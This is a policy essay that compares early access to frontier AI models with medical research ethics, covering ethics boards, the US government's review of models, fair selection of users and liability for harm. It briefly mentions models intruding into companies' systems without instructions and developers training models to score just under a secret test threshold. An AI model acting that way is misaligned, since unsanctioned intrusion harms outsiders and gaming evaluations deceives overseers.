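An ethics board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest can answer questions but cannot take part in the decision. The board may approve a study only if the researchers have minimised the risks, if the expected benefits and knowledge justify the remaining risks, and if participants are selected fairly.

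The fairness rule grew out of scandals. From 1932 to 1972, US health officials watched syphilis run its course in about 400 Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. A national commission responded with the Belmont Report of 1979. It said that researchers should not choose people because they are poor, confined or easy to manipulate, and that the groups that carry the risks of research should share in its benefits.

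Keeping people out can be unfair too. In 1977 the FDA advised companies to exclude women who could become pregnant from early drug trials, and it reversed this advice only in 1993. In the meantime, doctors prescribed drugs to women based on trials that had enrolled mostly men.

Ethics boards can be lenient. In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal programmes, submitted a fake study of an invented surgical gel to three boards. Two rejected the study, but one, a commercial board, approved it. A company that pays a commercial board can take its business elsewhere next time, which gives the board a reason to be lenient. AI developers that hire their own safety auditors will give those auditors the same reason.

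### How the US government became a gatekeeper

US officials grew worried after Anthropic warned about Mythos's hacking capabilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a government review of the most capable models. Officials use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Developers can then give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. An earlier version of the order had asked for 90 days, the Miami Herald reports.

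Review under Trump's executive order was voluntary, and the order explicitly ruled out mandatory approval (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*).

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a compulsory power, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Fable 5 had been public for three days. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British security think tank RUSI, explains that Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid the difficulty of complying with such an order.

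Lutnick relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order arose from a disagreement about how serious a particular jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) was. The next day David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 recklessly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic later restored both models.

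On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers that the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that the administration requested the limit, although OpenAI had judged that the model did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold.

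In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Quartz (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, connected the new role to a government programme called Gold Eagle, but both were repeating CNBC's account, so they add little independent evidence. The GPT-5.6 Sol episode is better evidence because OpenAI confirmed it.

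Approved companies became known as "trusted partners". The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership was perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

The administration finished its review framework on 1 August and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others three days later. It did not plan to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

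In October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force began work with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for parts of their accord. The companies will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists January dates for control standards and board reviews. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so a company that misses a deadline may face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

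### Should officials choose the early users?

Officials know things that developers do not. An applicant that looks like an ordinary security firm may be a front for a foreign intelligence service, and only a government is likely to have the secret information that reveals it. OpenAI agrees in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no private company can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence. Unlike developers, officials also don't earn money from each customer they approve.

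OpenAI nonetheless objected to the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol. It described them as a temporary step and said government approval of customers should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI wants to sell its models, so its objection is partly self-interested. But a temporary measure can easily last if no law sets an end date.

The June order against Anthropic drew harsher criticism. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis. He had read an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. This is a good argument about Fable 5, but it is weaker for Mythos 5, which had fewer filters.

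The FDA also has the power to refuse early access, and few people think it abuses that power. It applies published criteria, and patients can challenge the rules in court, as the Abigail Alliance did. Outsiders can check that it allows 99% of requests for single patients. Nobody outside the administration could calculate a similar rate for trusted partners. RUSI draws the same contrast with the European Union, whose AI Office can demand information and evaluate models, but under powers set out in a public law.

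Secrecy may also favour the largest developers. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The administration had previewed it with selected companies and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the talks. A start-up cannot prepare for a test whose threshold it doesn't know. But three people quoted by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* said the framework would exempt open-weight models. That would help many small developers, but open-weight models are also the only ones that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

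Keeping the questions in the classified test secret is reasonable, because a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. But this does not justify hiding how a company can apply to be a trusted partner or why officials turned it down.

A government that picks customers in private can also favour its political allies. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because the Pentagon had designated it a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block dangerous models, but only for risks in four areas (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and with protections against political favouritism.

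Anthropic's proposal to Congress was narrower than many safety campaigners wanted. In October Politico published a leaked draft of the bill. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe enough to sell, whereas under this threshold an AI company could still release a model that seemed likely to disable a few hospitals.

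Other campaigners want Congress to take the decision away from companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) helped lead the call to publish the framework. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports asked for mandatory, government-written standards with compulsory independent audits.

Three pending bills would partly achieve this. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

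| Bill | Who would test models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before each release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

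The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the bills with a Republican sponsor. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself". The bills mainly concern whether a model may be released at all, so Congress would still need to decide who may have access first.

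### Who misses out?

In most research that worries ethicists, participants carry the risks and other people get the benefits. Early access to a cyber-capable model often reverses this, because the approved company gets a valuable tool while many of the people at risk from a leak have no access to it. Fair selection for AI therefore depends more on justifying the choice to people outside the programme than on protecting those inside it.

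Four groups have had particular trouble getting in:

- **Small firms** rarely protect enough people to qualify for a list based on importance, and they can't easily lobby the White House.
- **Open-source maintainers** may be essential to security but have no company, security team or lawyer to support an application. Many also live outside the United States.
- **Other countries** depend on American decisions. The June order cut off allies and adversaries alike.
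- **Independent safety researchers** usually maintain no critical software, so a programme for defenders has little reason to admit them. RUSI adds that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it.

The nationality rule was the hardest to defend. It would have stopped a German maintainer from repairing software that American hospitals use, but it would not have kept out an American criminal with a stolen login. RUSI also warns that such orders push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If defenders abroad switch to such models, no US vetting scheme will control their tools, and the United States will lose influence over how they use them.

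A selection committee that grants early access also gives the recipient a commercial advantage, whether or not it means to. A security firm with a restricted model can find flaws that its competitors miss, and advertise that it did. RUSI notes that early-access status can help a company hold off rivals and win government contracts.

Medical providers have had to choose which patients receive scarce treatments, with mixed success. In the early 1960s, a kidney centre in Seattle had too few dialysis machines, and an anonymous committee of local citizens decided which patients would live. The members considered patients' income, marital status and church attendance. The public was appalled when a magazine described how the committee worked.

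Choosing defenders by how many people their software protects is much easier to justify, for the same reason that nurses get a vaccine early in an epidemic. But the criteria should be public, because people who decide in private who matters tend to favour those who resemble them, as the Seattle committee did.

A better precedent dates from 2015, when the drug company Janssen asked New York University to set up an independent committee to review requests for unapproved drugs. Doctors, ethicists and patient representatives considered each request without knowing the patient's name, then advised the company, which made the final decision. An AI developer could set up a similar committee of security experts and representatives of small businesses and the public. This committee would need to know applicants' names, because vetting depends on identity. It could still publish its criteria, give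 reasons for refusals and hear appeals. If two applicants had equally good claims to a single place, it could draw lots.

The government should keep a veto for cases where it has secret evidence that an applicant is dangerous. A judge or inspector with security clearance could review a sample of these vetoes, so officials would know that somebody might check their reasons.

### Who pays when medicine causes harm?

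No general US rule requires a sponsor to compensate someone injured in a trial. If a study carries more than minimal risk, the consent form must say whether compensation or treatment is available, but it may say that neither is. The form cannot make volunteers give up their right to sue for negligence. The European Union, by contrast, requires its members to make sure that trial participants have access to compensation, for example through insurance that the sponsor buys.

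Vaccines have their own compensation schemes because they benefit everybody but occasionally injure healthy people. Under a 1986 US law, manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and the money goes into a compensation fund. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness. If they suffer an injury on an official list within a set time after vaccination, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it. The fund has paid more than $5 billion.

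A separate US scheme for emergency products, including COVID-19 vaccines, shows how a compensation fund can fall short. It gives people one year to claim and pays nothing for pain and suffering. By 2025, more than 13,000 people had filed claims over COVID-19 products, and only a few dozen had received money. The law also protects manufacturers from most lawsuits, so many of the others had no other way to seek compensation.

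These schemes mainly cover people who took the vaccine or joined the trial, with an exception for the oral polio vaccine. It contains a weakened live virus, which can spread from a vaccinated child to other people and, very rarely, paralyse them. The 1986 law lets people who caught polio this way claim from the fund without having had the vaccine, and Britain's vaccine damage scheme has a similar provision. This is the closest medical precedent for compensating victims of an early-access AI model, and it exists because people knew how the vaccine could harm those who hadn't taken it.

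### What could a harmed outsider recover today?

Suppose an early user's AI agent breaks into a clinic's network and destroys its records. The clinic never signed the developer's contract, so any limit on damages in that contract does not bind it, but it usually cannot claim under the contract either. It has to rely on tort law, which covers harm between people who may have no agreement. The main tort is negligence, for which the clinic must show that somebody owed it a duty of care, acted carelessly and so caused its loss.

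How difficult that would be depends on what happened.

| Source of the harm | Whom the clinic might sue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An approved user deliberately attacks it | The user, or the developer for careless vetting | The user may have no money, and a court may decide that the crime broke the link between the vetting and the harm |
| A thief attacks it through a stolen account | The account's owner or the developer, for poor security | The clinic must prove which account the thief used and what precaution would have stopped the theft |
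| The model breaks in without instructions | The developer, the user or both | Laws against hacking generally require intent, and the developer and user can blame each other |

The clinic would also need evidence that perhaps only the developer has, such as the model's logs. It might not even know it had grounds for a claim, like the two companies that had not noticed Claude's intrusions until Anthropic told them. Courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so the clinic might recover the cost of restoring its records, but a supplier that lost sales because the clinic closed for a week would probably get nothing.

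If the clinic won, who finally paid could still depend on the contract, because developers' terms can require a customer to cover the developer's losses when someone else sues. A small security firm might then pay for a fault in a model it had no way to inspect.

Product liability would make the clinic's case easier, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. But US courts have not settled whether to treat an AI model as a product. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, adds that Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws did not address liability for harm that AI systems cause. The European Union's new product liability rules do cover software, and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under them, so the clinic could not, though a patient injured in the attack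 might. The rules also exclude damage to property or data used only for work.

### What the US bills would change

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people file product liability claims in federal court, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

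The draft SAFE AI Act addresses the clinic's problem most directly. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The clinic could sue the developer even though nobody meant the model to break in. The same rule would also apply to Mythos 5's entry into a security company's database.

It might not help victims of a deliberate attack by an approved user, since the model would be doing what the user intended. It also would not help soon, because most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start and Congress has not passed the draft.

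### Strict liability, insurance or a fund?

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts have long applied it to activities such as blasting with explosives, where precautions cannot remove the danger and the neighbours get little in return. Strict liability suits early access because the developer chooses when to release a model and profits from it, while outsiders can do little to protect themselves.

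The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has written a model law for US states along these lines. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis (2026)) would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. According to the institute's summary, it would cancel contracts that make others cover a developer's losses, and bar liability waivers and forced arbitration. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue, and would keep their existing legal claims (Future of Life Institute (2026)). But the law covers only catastrophes, so the clinic would need a different one.

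Strict liability charges a developer for the harm its model causes without paying it for the harm its model prevents. Suppose releasing a model to defenders would save strangers $500 million in losses and cause $50 million in harm, and the developer expected $30 million in profit before any damages. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $20 million, so it would withhold a model that prevents ten times as much harm as it causes. Governments could correct this by paying for part of a programme that mostly benefits the public. Liability for defenders also needs care because, in Gans's model, making a bank pay for all the harm from a breach can lead attackers to hurry.

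Strict liability also works less well when the harm could exceed everything a company owns. If a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of causing $200 billion in damage, the expected harm is $200 million a year. But the developer can lose no more than $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million a year. It has too little reason to spend on prevention, and most of the victims' losses would go uncompensated.

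Compulsory insurance would guarantee some money for victims, and insurers could charge careless developers more and require better security. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, concludes that insurance improves incentives when AI companies have little capital, but it identifies several gaps. One is that a single event, such as an attack on a widely used program, could produce a huge number of claims at once. Insurers also need data to set a price. Even a trial with 200 organisations and no serious events cannot rule out a 1.5% rate of such events, so an insurer might charge for that rate or refuse to offer cover.

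A compensation fund could pay people whom the other approaches miss, such as victims of an attacker nobody can identify. Suppose a programme has 500 accounts, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of compromise, and the average compromise costs outsiders $20 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so a yearly levy of $20,000 per account would cover it on average. A flat levy gives nobody a reason to be careful, so an account with ten times the risk should be charged ten times as much.

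The US nuclear industry combines all three approaches in a scheme that protects the public around a power station. The operator pays for a serious accident without victims having to prove fault. Each site must have about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Because all the operators may have to pay for one company's accident, they have a strong reason to watch one another's safety.

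AI developers could share costs in the same way. The developer would be strictly liable when its model harms an outsider without being instructed to, or when an intruder gains access through its systems or a supplier's. An approved user would be the first to pay for attacks it commits on purpose. Each programme would carry insurance, and all frontier developers would pay into a fund to cover larger losses and harm by unidentified attackers. As under the American polio rule, people who never used the product should be able to claim. But they should also remain free to sue, in case the fund pays too little.

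Money cannot make up for every harm. An insurer can pay to restore a clinic's records, but a $16 billion fund would be trivial after a pandemic that killed millions, and it could not compensate the people who died. A developer's ability to pay should therefore never count as a reason to release a model with that kind of risk.
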